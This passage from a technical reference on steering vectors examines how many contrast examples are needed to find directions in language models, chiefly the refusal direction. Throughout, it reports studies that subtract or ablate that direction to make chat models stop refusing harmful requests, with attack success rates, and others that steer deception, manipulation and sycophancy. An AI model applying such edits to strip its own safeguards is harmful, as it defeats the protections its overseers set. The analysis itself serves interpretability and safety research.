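|h⁺ − h⁻ − v|²

as small as possible. This is the squared distance between each steered activation h⁻ + v and its partner h⁺. The derivative with respect to v is zero when v equals the average of h⁺ − h⁻, and the quantity has no other minimum. The result holds for any distribution of pairs whose averages are finite. It is the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers is the one number with the smallest average squared distance to them.

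The first principal component of the differences is the direction in which they vary most, so it can describe the noise rather than the signal. If every pair had the same difference, the mean would recover it from one pair, but there would be no principal component because nothing varies. In the toy table, the differences (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 5) vary only along (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.14, ignoring its sign, with their mean. The principal component finds the signal when the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show the behaviour, because then the variation lies along the signal.

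Im and Li show that a classifier's first training step, starting from zero, points exactly along the mean difference, but later steps can move away from it, especially with few samples. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions can separate the two sets perfectly, and the examples alone don't determine which of them the model uses.

Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in a 7B Llama chat model. In multiple-choice questions, the mean difference performed best on every behaviour. For refusal, adding its vector gave the refusing option an average probability of 88 percent, compared with 79 percent for the classifier and about 64 percent for each of two principal-component methods. In free-text answers, the mean difference performed best on only four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier shifted willingness to accept correction much more than the mean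 difference did.

The theorem is about distances between activations and doesn't guarantee any change in behaviour. Subtracting the refusal vector cut the probability of the refusing option to 23 percent in the multiple-choice questions. In the free-text test, GPT-4 rated refusal at 10 out of 10 when the researchers added a vector built from free-text answers and 9.6 when they subtracted it. The theorem also applies only when the activations being moved don't yet show the behaviour. When Im and Li added the vectors on questions where the model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour, the probability of that answer fell by 7 to 53 points.

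### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept changes the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with the same random noise, and the concept raises only the first. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), but the concept moves activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't change.

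Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. Their best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. But the mean difference was better for steering. At equal side effects, the best detector of truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. Across ten layer depths, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

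The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. But when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detecting and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

This helps to explain why small samples can be enough for steering. The better detector requires estimating how the noise in each coordinate relates to the noise in every other, which means millions of numbers in a space with thousands of dimensions. The mean difference requires only two averages. It was also the better direction for steering, or close to it, at least for truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test refusal or directional ablation.

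A mean difference can still point the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) derived mean differences from the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. They searched for vectors that detected a concept well but had the opposite of the intended effect when added, and collected three for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, with refusal among the concepts. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked examples correctly 97 percent of the time, yet adding it more strongly made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. Because the researchers searched for such vectors, the 45 they collected don't show how common these vectors are.

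A further experiment suggests that inverted vectors are common enough to matter. Inference-Time Intervention, an established method, selects the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all toward the examples that show it. Torop and colleagues estimated which of the selected heads had inverted vectors and reversed the push in those. This improved steering in 27 of 30 tests, by 0.9 to 138 percent.

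A test estimated which vectors were inverted by measuring how steering one head changed later-layer heads that also detected the concept. An ordinary vector made the later heads' outputs look more as if the concept were present, and an inverted one made them look more as if it were absent. The test classified 81 percent of the collected vectors correctly without generating any text. The vectors came from single heads, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream. If they do, adding examples won't correct an inverted vector, because it will only bring the estimate closer to a mean difference that has the opposite effect.

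## How many examples published studies needed

Most studies report only how many examples they used. If a vector from 128 harmful requests stops a model from refusing, then 128 were enough for that model, but 60 or 10 might have been enough too. To find the smallest number, a researcher has to derive the vector again from fewer and fewer examples and test each version on new requests. Researchers have done this for harmless concepts, but the refusal studies below either used one fixed number or mentioned a smaller one without giving results.

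Studies also count in different units. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, which are 256 texts but correspond to 128 pairs. In Braun's data, a pair is one question with two alternative answers, so 150 pairs need only 150 questions. Yang and colleagues count labelled rows, and two rows make a pair.

### A hundred or more requests

Young's automated search used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts for each edit. Arditi and colleagues used 320 requests in total for each model, including 64 for choosing among the candidate vectors. Their harmful requests came from four public datasets and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They needed no harmful answers because they recorded the activations before the model began its reply.

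These 320 requests were enough for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which fits the earlier point that a wider residual stream doesn't by itself require more examples. But all 13 models shared one set of requests, so the result is weaker evidence about sample size than the number of models suggests. If that set was unusually good, it would have helped every model.

Before the paper came out, the same team described the work in a spring 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which mentions that fewer requests also gave good results. The post gives no measurements for the smaller sample, so it is unclear how good the results were or whether they held for every model.

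Another result in the post hints at why a modest number of examples might be enough. The team pooled the activations from harmful and harmless requests and looked for the directions in which they varied most. In the middle and later layers, the first principal component clearly separated the two groups, and beyond a certain layer it was identical to the difference of means. At those layers, the gap between the two groups was the largest single source of variation, even though the requests also differed in many other ways.

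That limits the noise in any one direction, but the number of examples needed depends on the noise summed over all directions. Suppose a pair's noise in any single direction has 5 percent of the squared length of the signal. The gap between the groups would then dominate a plot of the principal components. But if the noise were spread over 500 directions, its total would be 25 times the signal's squared length, and a vector from ten pairs would have a cosine of about 0.53 with the true direction. The plots are therefore consistent with needing either ten pairs or a hundred.

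### Ten draws of the same size

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of 128 examples affects the vector. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B, two chat models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base. Tülu's fine-tuning data is public. They pooled several thousand examples from seven safety datasets and sorted the requests by whether the dataset's own answer refused or complied. Then they drew 128 of each kind at random, ten times, and compared the ten vectors with one from the whole pool.

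They subtracted each vector on harmful requests to produce compliance and added it on harmless ones to produce refusal. They tried a range of strengths and counted a request as flipped if any strength produced a coherent answer of the intended kind. Requests the model already answered that way without steering didn't count. A second language model judged the answers.

| | Tülu, ten draws | Tülu, whole pool | Llama, ten draws | Llama, whole pool |
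|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flipped to compliance | 93.7% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Harmless requests flipped to refusal | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Requests lost to broken text | 2.9% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Using thousands of examples instead of 256 raised the share of harmful requests flipped by only 1.2 points on Tülu and 1.5 on Llama. Across draws of 256, the average of the first two rows ranged from 94.9 to 98.1 percent on Tülu and from 92.9 to 96.5 percent on Llama, so on both models at least one draw did better than the whole pool. For these two models, then, it hardly matters which 128 requests of each kind a researcher draws from such a pool. The choice of dataset matters much more, since vectors from single datasets scored from 67 to 96 percent on Llama.

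The scoring makes it hard to see what the extra examples add. As calculated earlier for a fairly noisy behaviour, a vector from 128 pairs needs only about 1.1 times the strength of a perfect one. Bodin and colleagues tried strengths in whole-number steps and took the best result for each request, so a 10 percent difference in the strength needed would rarely show. The median lowest strength that flipped a request was the same for the draws and the whole pool on all five benchmarks for Tülu, and on four of the five for Llama. A test at one fixed strength would have flipped fewer requests and might have shown a clearer difference between the vectors.

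Most of the scores are also close to 100 percent, so a larger sample couldn't improve them much. Every draw was the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether 128 examples of each kind were barely enough or several times too many.

### From 150 pairs down to ten

Braun varied the sample size in steps of 15 pairs for 36 behaviours, but measured only how stable the vectors were. For most behaviours, the vector's cosine similarity with the 500-pair reference vector passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases, and used 250 in the other experiments to be safe.

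Both thresholds are easier to pass than they look, because the subsets were part of the reference, but the noise model from the previous section can correct for the overlap. If ρ is the noise in a single pair relative to the signal, a subset of n pairs should have a cosine with the reference of about

√((1 + ρ/500) / (1 + ρ/n))

The term ρ/500 in the numerator comes from the noise that the subset and the reference share. A behaviour that reaches exactly 0.95 with 150 pairs must have a ρ of about 24. The table shows the formula's values for such a behaviour at other sample sizes. These are calculated values, not Braun's measurements.

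| Pairs | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine with the reference if there were no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The overlap changes the figures by only about 0.02 here because the signal is strong. It has a larger effect on the number of pairs needed. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction takes about 225 pairs, though 150 appear to be enough. The effect would be largest for behaviours with a weak signal, where much of the apparent agreement would come from the overlap. Braun could have avoided the problem without collecting more data by computing the reference from 250 of the pairs and drawing the subsets from the other 250.

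Braun's figures don't translate directly into the number of harmful requests needed. Each pair in this experiment used the same question with two different short answers, so topic, wording and length cancelled almost completely. A harmful request and a harmless one rarely share any of these, which adds noise, but they may also differ more than two answer letters do, giving a stronger signal. Braun's data can't show which effect is stronger.

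Another measurement in the thesis can be used to estimate from the examples themselves how many are needed. Braun divided the length of each pair's difference by the length of the average difference. This ratio is close to 1 when the differences all agree, and rises when they point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the average. The behaviours that responded best to steering had the lowest ratios. In the noise model the ratio is about √(1 + ρ), so a ratio of 2 means ρ is about 3 and 13 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.9. A ratio of 5 means ρ is about 24, and reaching the same cosine takes a little over 100 pairs.

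A researcher could therefore use the ratio from a small pilot to work out how many pairs to collect, but that ratio would be too low because the pilot's average still contains noise, which makes the average too long. With ten pairs and a ρ of 24, the ratio would be about 2.7 instead of 5, and ten pairs of pure noise would give about 3.2. Because 2.7 and 3.2 are so close, a pilot of ten pairs can identify a very clean behaviour but can hardly distinguish a noisy one from no shared direction.

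### Fifty examples of each kind

A study of a harmless behaviour gives some idea of how well vectors from about 50 examples agree. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pruning sets a large share of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. The pruned models often found the right answer but then kept repeating themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers wanted a steering vector that would make the models stop.

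They took a stretch of reasoning that already contained the correct answer and had a pruned model continue it many times. Some continuations ended and others looped. They averaged the activations over each continuation, subtracted the looping average from the ending average, and averaged these differences over many starting points. Because both groups continued the same text, everything specific to the problem cancelled.

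They did this separately for versions of the same model with different shares of the weights removed. Each version of the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, supplied at least 50 examples of each kind. The vectors from its versions with 40 to 60 percent of the weights removed had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.83. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 to 70 percent removed, the similarities were at least 0.87.

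If the samples were independent and pruning made no difference, a cosine of 0.83 between two vectors would mean that each had a cosine of about 0.91 with the direction they share. Neither condition holds. Pruning changes the model, which should lower the agreement, but the versions continued reasoning on problems from the same benchmark, which may raise it. Each example was also an average over a long stretch of text, which made it less noisy than a single token's activation. A researcher who records one activation per request would therefore need more examples to reach the same agreement. Nguyen and colleagues found that their vector made pruned models stop more often and answer more accurately, but they built the vectors for those tests from a separate set of problems.

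### More examples and stronger steering

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covers 50 behaviours, several of which are misaligned traits such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five instructions that call for it and five that call for the opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each instruction with 20 questions. They then computed a difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B from the resulting 100 examples of each kind.

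The 100 examples on each side aren't independent, because they share only five instructions. Any peculiarity in the wording of one instruction affects a fifth of them, and adding more questions doesn't reduce that effect. For this source of error, a vector from all 200 examples may be no more precise than a vector from ten.

That sample was still enough to bring out the misaligned traits. A GPT-4.1 judge gave the steered model an average of 71.3 out of 100 on these traits, compared with 69.4 for the same model when instructed to take on the trait. But over all 50 behaviours, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for instructed answers. By the stricter standards set out earlier, these vectors change behaviour on new requests but often don't produce competent answers. The study doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the sample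 size, since instructions and steering differ in many other ways.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples, and show the results for the vegan persona, a harmless behaviour. As in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, larger samples allowed stronger steering. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they aren't independent evidence.

As the number of examples grew, the measured difference between the two sides shrank, yet steering improved. This supports the explanation in the previous section, because leftover noise in a small sample makes the average difference longer. If ρ is 24, a vector from ten pairs is about 1.85 times as long as the signal, and one from 100 pairs is about 1.1 times as long. At the same strength setting, the ten-pair vector therefore pushes the activations about 1.7 times as far, and all of the extra push goes in irrelevant directions, so it would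 make sense for its output to become incoherent sooner.

Bas and Novak conclude that collecting more examples is better than searching for pairs that differ as much as possible. Their data supports collecting more examples for one persona, but they didn't test whether a few carefully matched pairs could work as well as many carelessly matched ones.

### From 72 pairs down to three

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of small samples, on the Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They had a language model write 72 pairs of answers for each of 500 harmless concepts. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. For 50 concepts, they derived steering methods from all 144 answers, then from 72, 36, 12 and 6 answers (three pairs).

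A language-model judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. A method's gain is its combined score minus that of the unsteered model. A vector that forces the concept into every answer therefore gains nothing if the answers stop making sense.

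On the 9B model, the difference of means kept a relatively large share of its full gain with only a few examples, as did HyperSteer, a separate network that produces a steering vector from a written description of the concept. Several methods that learn by gradient descent, including LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, needed more data to approach their full performance. The gains didn't always grow with the number of examples, and each concept had only ten test prompts, so small differences between dataset sizes may mean little.

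Yang and colleagues report exact gains for 24 answers (12 pairs), averaged over five random draws. In their test of whether steering carries over to other languages, they also report gains for the same methods with all 144 answers, measured on English prompts. The table shows both sets of gains.

| Method | 2B, 24 answers | 2B, 144 answers | 9B, 24 answers | 9B, 144 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
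| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Classifier weights | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Vector optimised by gradient descent | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Written instruction | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

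The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and possibly different concepts. The last row, which gives the gain from a written instruction that asks for the concept, shows roughly how much this matters. The instruction uses none of the training answers, so its gain should be the same in both columns, but it differs by 7 percent on the small model and 3 percent on the large one. Much larger differences probably come from the amount of training data.

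With 12 pairs, the difference of means achieved about 60 percent of its full gain on the 9B model but only about 12 percent on the 2B model. The 2B model's gain of 0.03 was hardly above what the same method achieved with shuffled labels. So the finding that a difference of means keeps most of its effect with few examples holds for the 9B model at this sample size, but looks doubtful for the 2B model. This may be because the larger model represents these concepts more cleanly, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

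Even where the difference of means keeps most of its effect, the effect is small. It gains 0.21 on the 9B model, compared with 1.06 for asking for the concept. A method can get close to its maximum effect with few examples because that maximum is low.

A method that keeps a smaller share of its full performance with little data can still outperform one that keeps more. A-PSR, which learns a direction together with a rule for how strongly to apply it to each token, was among the methods that needed more examples to approach their full performance. With 12 pairs of answers, it still gained more than four times as much as the difference of means on the 9B model and more than twenty times as much on the 2B model, so it would be the better choice for a researcher who has that little data and isn't comparing methods.

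That comparison is not quite fair, because the difference of means gets only the 24 answers, while A-PSR also gets an instruction for each concept, written by a language model. HyperSteer trains one network for all concepts, so it has its 24 answers about one concept plus what it learned from the others. This extra information amounts to hidden examples in the sense discussed earlier, although it comes in a different form.

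Yang and colleagues also measured how much the gain varied between five draws of 24 answers. For the difference of means on the 2B model, the typical standard deviation for one concept was 0.039, larger than the average gain of 0.027. With shuffled labels it was 0.034, so most of the variation remained even when the vector contained no information about the concept. The variation probably comes from random differences in the generated text as well as in the vectors. Detecting an effect this small for a single concept would take far more than 20 test prompts and five draws.

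Refusal may need fewer examples than an average concept. Steering towards a concept means making the model bring up a subject it would otherwise leave out, while still answering the question. A refusal vector acts on a choice that safety training has already taught the model to make, between two kinds of answer that both come easily to it. Removing the direction from every layer also needs no steering strength, which Yang and colleagues had to choose for each method and then keep fixed. The results of Arditi and colleagues and of Bodin and colleagues make it plausible that refusal needs far fewer examples. But Bodin and colleagues tested only samples of 128 requests of each kind, and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* mentions a smaller sample without giving measurements, so there is no measured curve for refusal to compare with this one.

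### One pair

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, names the number of contrast examples as one of the main differences between steering methods. Activation Addition, developed by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, uses the fewest, a single pair of prompts.

One pair can be enough if its two prompts differ in little besides the concept. A single pair has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction only if its noise is less than half as long as the signal. In the behaviour with a ρ of 24, the noise is about five times as long as the signal, so a single pair would have a cosine of only 0.2. Two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" have the same length, grammar and context, so their noise may well be close to low enough for a cosine of 0.9. Two requests taken from public collections, one about fraud and one about gardening, almost certainly differ in too many other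 ways.

A researcher with one pair also can't measure the noise from the examples. With two pairs she could compare their differences, and with 64 she could compare the vectors from each half. With one, she can only test the vector by steering the model and reading the answers. If the vector fails, she can't tell whether the pair was bad, the strength was wrong or the model has no single direction for the concept.

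If a researcher tries 20 word pairs and keeps the one that works best, the 19 she discards also count as examples she used, even if she doesn't report them. Their results are a better guide than the best pair's to how well the next pair will work.

### Optimising on very little data

Errors in an averaged vector can come only from the examples. Gradient descent has more ways to go wrong, because it can produce any vector that makes the target output more likely. The vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and the target may be a few dozen words, so many different vectors can fit. One might make the model more willing to help in general, another might favour the exact words of the target, and a third might work only with the phrasing of the training prompt. The training examples can't distinguish between these vectors, because all three make the target likely.

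The probability of the target on the training examples, the usual sign of success, is misleading here because it rises steadily whichever kind of vector the search finds. With one example it can rise almost to certainty. A longer search can even make the vector worse on new requests while improving it on the training request. The researcher therefore has to test on new requests, and if she uses those to decide when to stop, she needs another set for the final test.

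The gains in the table above are uneven. With 24 answers, the vector optimised by gradient descent gained slightly more than the difference of means on the 2B model (0.07 compared with 0.03), but it gained nothing on the 9B model, where the difference of means gained 0.21. With all 144 answers, the optimised vector gained 0.36 on the 2B model, more than the difference of means, but only 0.06 on the 9B model. More data helped on both models, but a lack of data was clearly not the main problem on the 9B model. With 24 answers, LoRA, which adjusts far more numbers than a single vector has, kept about half of its full gain on the 2B model and about a seventh on the 9B model.

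Researchers have also reported that vectors optimised on a single example can generalise to other requests, a claim that this reference does not assess.

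## How the choice of examples and behaviour changes the number

In the noise model, reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction took 13 pairs for one behaviour and over 100 for another. The difference comes from ρ, the ratio of noise to signal in a single pair. ρ depends on both the behaviour and how the researcher builds the contrast, so a number of pairs that was enough in one study may be far too small in another, even for the same behaviour.

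### How closely the pairs agree

Braun measured how closely the differences within a behaviour's pairs align. This directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. In the toy table, the three differences have cosines of 1, 0.96 and 0.97 with their mean (3, 4), so their agreement is about 0.98. Differences that point in scattered directions have an agreement close to zero.

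With many pairs, the noise model gives an agreement of about 1/√(1 + ρ), which can be converted into a number of pairs. These are calculated values:

| Directional agreement | ρ | Approximate pairs for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 422 |

Halving the agreement at least quadruples the number of pairs needed.

Braun computed the agreement from 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average steering effects, and steering them backfired on fewer prompts. The separation between the two groups of activations also predicted success. Braun measured it by projecting the activations onto the line through the two group averages and comparing the gap between the groups with their spread. The groups barely overlapped for behaviours where steering worked well and overlapped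 heavily where it didn't.

Low agreement therefore increases the number of pairs needed for the vector to settle, and the vector still steers poorly once it has settled.

Braun also trained classifiers on the activations, and these separated the two groups completely even for behaviours that steering hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because some direction will almost always separate two groups of 500 activations when each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

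### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that such vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues followed this up in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Braun's thesis reports the same experiments, so the paper and the thesis count as one piece of evidence.

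One study measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. On about a third of the prompts, the gap moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 percent for the best behaviour to 50 percent for the worst, and a vector with no consistent effect would also produce 50 percent. If the effects on individual prompts follow a bell curve, a reversal rate of one third means the average effect is about 0.43 times their standard deviation.

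A shortage of examples can't explain most of these reversals. The vectors came from 250 examples, and Braun and colleagues report that repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples gave nearly the same vector each time, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The samples presumably overlapped, which would raise the similarity, but sampling noise was clearly small. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied too much for the researchers to compare prompt formats.

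Changing the prompt format didn't help much either. Vectors from the seven formats had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet all seven had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts, and a behaviour that steered badly with one format tended to steer badly with the others. Braun and colleagues conclude that some behaviours have no coherent direction. Another possible cause is overshooting. As described earlier, Im and Li found that adding a vector made an answer less likely when the model already favoured it, so a fixed push that helps on most prompts may go too far on prompts where the model already favours the answer.

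The experiments cover one model and multiple-choice questions. They don't show how often a refusal direction backfires.

### Turning a confound into noise

Averaging removes noise but keeps any difference that every pair shares. For example, suppose a researcher records activations at the letter that ends each multiple-choice answer, and the answer showing the behaviour is always A. Every difference then contains "A rather than B". If that part is five times as long as the signal, the cosine with the true direction can't exceed 0.2, no matter how many pairs the researcher uses.

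Assigning the letters at random turns the confound into noise. With 10 pairs, the remaining letter difference still limits the cosine to about 0.53, and with 100 pairs the limit rises to 0.89. Giving each letter to exactly half of the pairs removes the difference completely if the letter has the same effect in every pair, so balancing 10 pairs helps more than adding 90 unbalanced ones.

Topic and length are harder to balance, because researchers cannot assign topics to harmful requests at random. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, points out that cybersecurity and fraud are over-represented in public collections of harmful prompts. To reduce this problem, Winninger had a language model write a harmless counterpart with a similar structure for each harmful prompt, selected a subset that covered more topics, and spread the pairs over four languages.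 Simple classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 95 percent accuracy on a narrower, mostly English dataset, but did much worse on the new one, presumably because they had relied partly on peculiarities of the narrower dataset.

### The same count with different examples

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured sampling noise and the effect of changing datasets for the same kind of contrast. They computed a reference direction from thousands of harmful requests that Gemma 2 9B refused and thousands of harmless ones that it answered. Directions computed from only 32 requests of each kind had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with this reference, depending on the check. Under the noise model, this means ρ is between about 3 and 6, so 12 to 25 requests of each kind would be enough for a cosine of 0.9.

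A second reference came from XSTest, a dataset whose harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones. Its cosine with directions from the original collection averaged only 0.70. Sampling noise explains little of the drop, because 161 refused and 194 answered prompts are enough to keep the noise in the XSTest reference small. Most of the drop must come from systematic differences between the datasets.

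The definition of refusal also changes the direction. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and harmless ones that it answered. It was almost perpendicular to the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction, with a cosine of about 0.10. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered gave a direction with a cosine of about 0.47 to the usual one. The usual contrast varies the harmfulness of the request and the model's decision to refuse together, so its direction reflects both.

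The choice of examples affects how many requests a model stops refusing when a researcher removes the direction. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions, each from 32 refused requests of a single category, such as hate speech, unqualified advice or requests too incomplete to answer. Removing any one of these directions from Gemma 2 9B made the model stop refusing between 0 and 14 percent of 227 test requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixed set of 32 harmful requests made it stop refusing 76 percent. Each direction also used 32 harmless examples.

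They also built mixed sets by taking three requests from each category, 33 in total, and repeated this five times. In Qwen 7B, the share of refusals that ablation stopped ranged from 17 to 64 percent, depending only on which 33 requests they drew. When they took five requests from each category, 55 in total, the average was 2.5 to 8.3 points lower in all four models they tested. The decrease may be chance, given how much the results varied between draws, but the extra 22 requests produced no visible gain. They kept the harmless side at 32 throughout, so its noise didn't shrink.

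These results differ from those of Bodin and colleagues, whose ten random draws of 128 requests all worked about equally well. Their samples were four times as large, they subtracted the vector instead of ablating it, and they tried several strengths for each request. Each of these differences would hide variation between draws.

Joad and colleagues also compared directions derived from 32 requests with directions derived from up to 128 when *adding* them to Gemma to cause refusal. The refusal rates changed by at most 4 percentage points. But they used a strength at which the model refused almost everything, including harmless requests, so a better direction could not have raised the rates much.

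### Petrov's failed clean contrast

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that topic-matched contrasts failed on Qwen 3.5 2B. Matching is meant to cancel out topic in case it is a confound, leaving a purer refusal direction. For example, harmful requests about hacking would be paired with harmless ones about network security.

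Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote matching harmless prompts on the same subjects by hand. For comparison, Petrov also used an unmatched set of 400 general harmless instructions. Petrov clustered the differences between harmful and harmless prompts to get one direction per category, then removed all the categories' directions at once. The unedited model refused all ten test prompts. With the unmatched set, edits at six layers each stopped all ten refusals. With the matched set, no edit stopped more than one refusal, and making the directions perpendicular to one another stopped none.

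Petrov's explanation is that matching removes too much. The matched differences were about a tenth as long as the unmatched ones, and Petrov argues that removing such a short direction changes the activations too little to matter. On this account, the topic part of an unmatched difference matters only because it makes the direction long enough to have an effect.

This explanation doesn't fit well with how ablation works. The standard formula first divides the direction by its length, so its length has no effect. Length could matter only if Petrov's software skipped that step. Because the direction appears twice in the formula, one a tenth as long would then remove only a hundredth as much. The paper doesn't specify whether the software skipped the step. If it did, the failure may be an artefact of the direction's length.

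Petrov wrote 18 pairs of prompts on identical topics, where the model refused one prompt and answered the other, and measured how much of the difference the extracted directions captured. On average, the unmatched directions captured 69 percent and the matched ones, after the perpendicular step, captured 60 percent. That gap seems too small to explain why one kind of direction succeeded completely and the other failed completely.

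The matched harmless prompts may also have been too few. Petrov subtracted one harmless average per category, so any error in that average went into every difference in the category, and averaging those differences couldn't remove it. Petrov doesn't report how many prompts each harmless average used.

A sensitive topic may also be part of the reason a model refuses. In that case, a harmless question about network security triggers some of the refusal signal, and subtracting its activations removes part of what the researcher wanted to find. Whether topic is a confound depends on what causes the model to refuse, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

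Under the noise model, matching can lower or raise the number of examples needed. Suppose an unmatched pair has a signal of length 10 and noise of length 50, so that ρ is 25 and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 107 pairs. Matching shortens both the signal and the noise. If it reduces the signal to 4 and the noise to 8, ρ falls to 4 and about 17 pairs are enough. If the signal instead drops to 1, ρ rises to 64 and about 270 pairs are needed.

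Matching worked in at least some of the models in Winninger's experiments. The difference of means, apparently computed from the 500 training pairs, raised the attack success rate from 20 to 80 percent in Qwen 3 1.7B, from 2 to 51 percent in the 4B version, and from 1 to 65 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Winninger's matching was looser than Petrov's, since some harmless counterparts kept only the sentence structure and changed the topic.

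Petrov's result therefore shows that a carefully matched contrast can fail, but not that matching was the cause. The test used only ten prompts, which is enough to tell total failure from large success, but a true refusal rate of about 26 percent could still produce zero refusals out of ten. Most layers of Qwen 3.5 2B also use a different kind of attention from the models in earlier refusal studies, so the result may not carry over.

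### Refusal and broader misaligned traits

Small samples work unusually well for refusal because safety training rewards one kind of response to a wide range of requests, and that response sounds much the same whether the subject is fraud or weapons. The model also decides whether to refuse before it starts replying, so activations recorded just before the reply already reflect that decision.

Joad and colleagues found evidence of this shared response when they added each of their eleven directions to three chat models at increasing strength. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, yet all eleven produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the responses. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma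 explain that it was only an AI, while one from incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand.

Deception has no such standard response. A deceptive answer about a product's safety may have little in common with one about the model's own goals, and whether either is deceptive depends on the facts. The differences within pairs would then point in more varied directions, so the vector would need more pairs. A narrower trait, such as flattery in reviews of a user's writing, should need fewer pairs than sycophancy in general.

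The studies described so far don't test this prediction directly. Bas and Novak show results for different sample sizes only for the vegan persona, and Braun measured only how stable the vectors were. Comparing the estimates of ρ can't test it either, because the estimate for refusal (3 to 6) comes from Gemma and unmatched requests, while those for Braun's behaviours (up to about 24 for most) come from Llama and matched answers.

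Emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, may behave differently from ordinary traits. A researcher with the model from before and after fine-tuning can run both on the same prompts and subtract their activations, which cancels topic, wording and length. If the fine-tuning shifted the activations in much the same way on every prompt, a few prompts would be enough to find the shift. But any count of what it took to produce the harmful behaviour should include the fine-tuning examples. The shift would also include everything else the fine-tuning changed, such as a habit of writing code, and using more prompts wouldn't remove that.

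### One refusal direction or several

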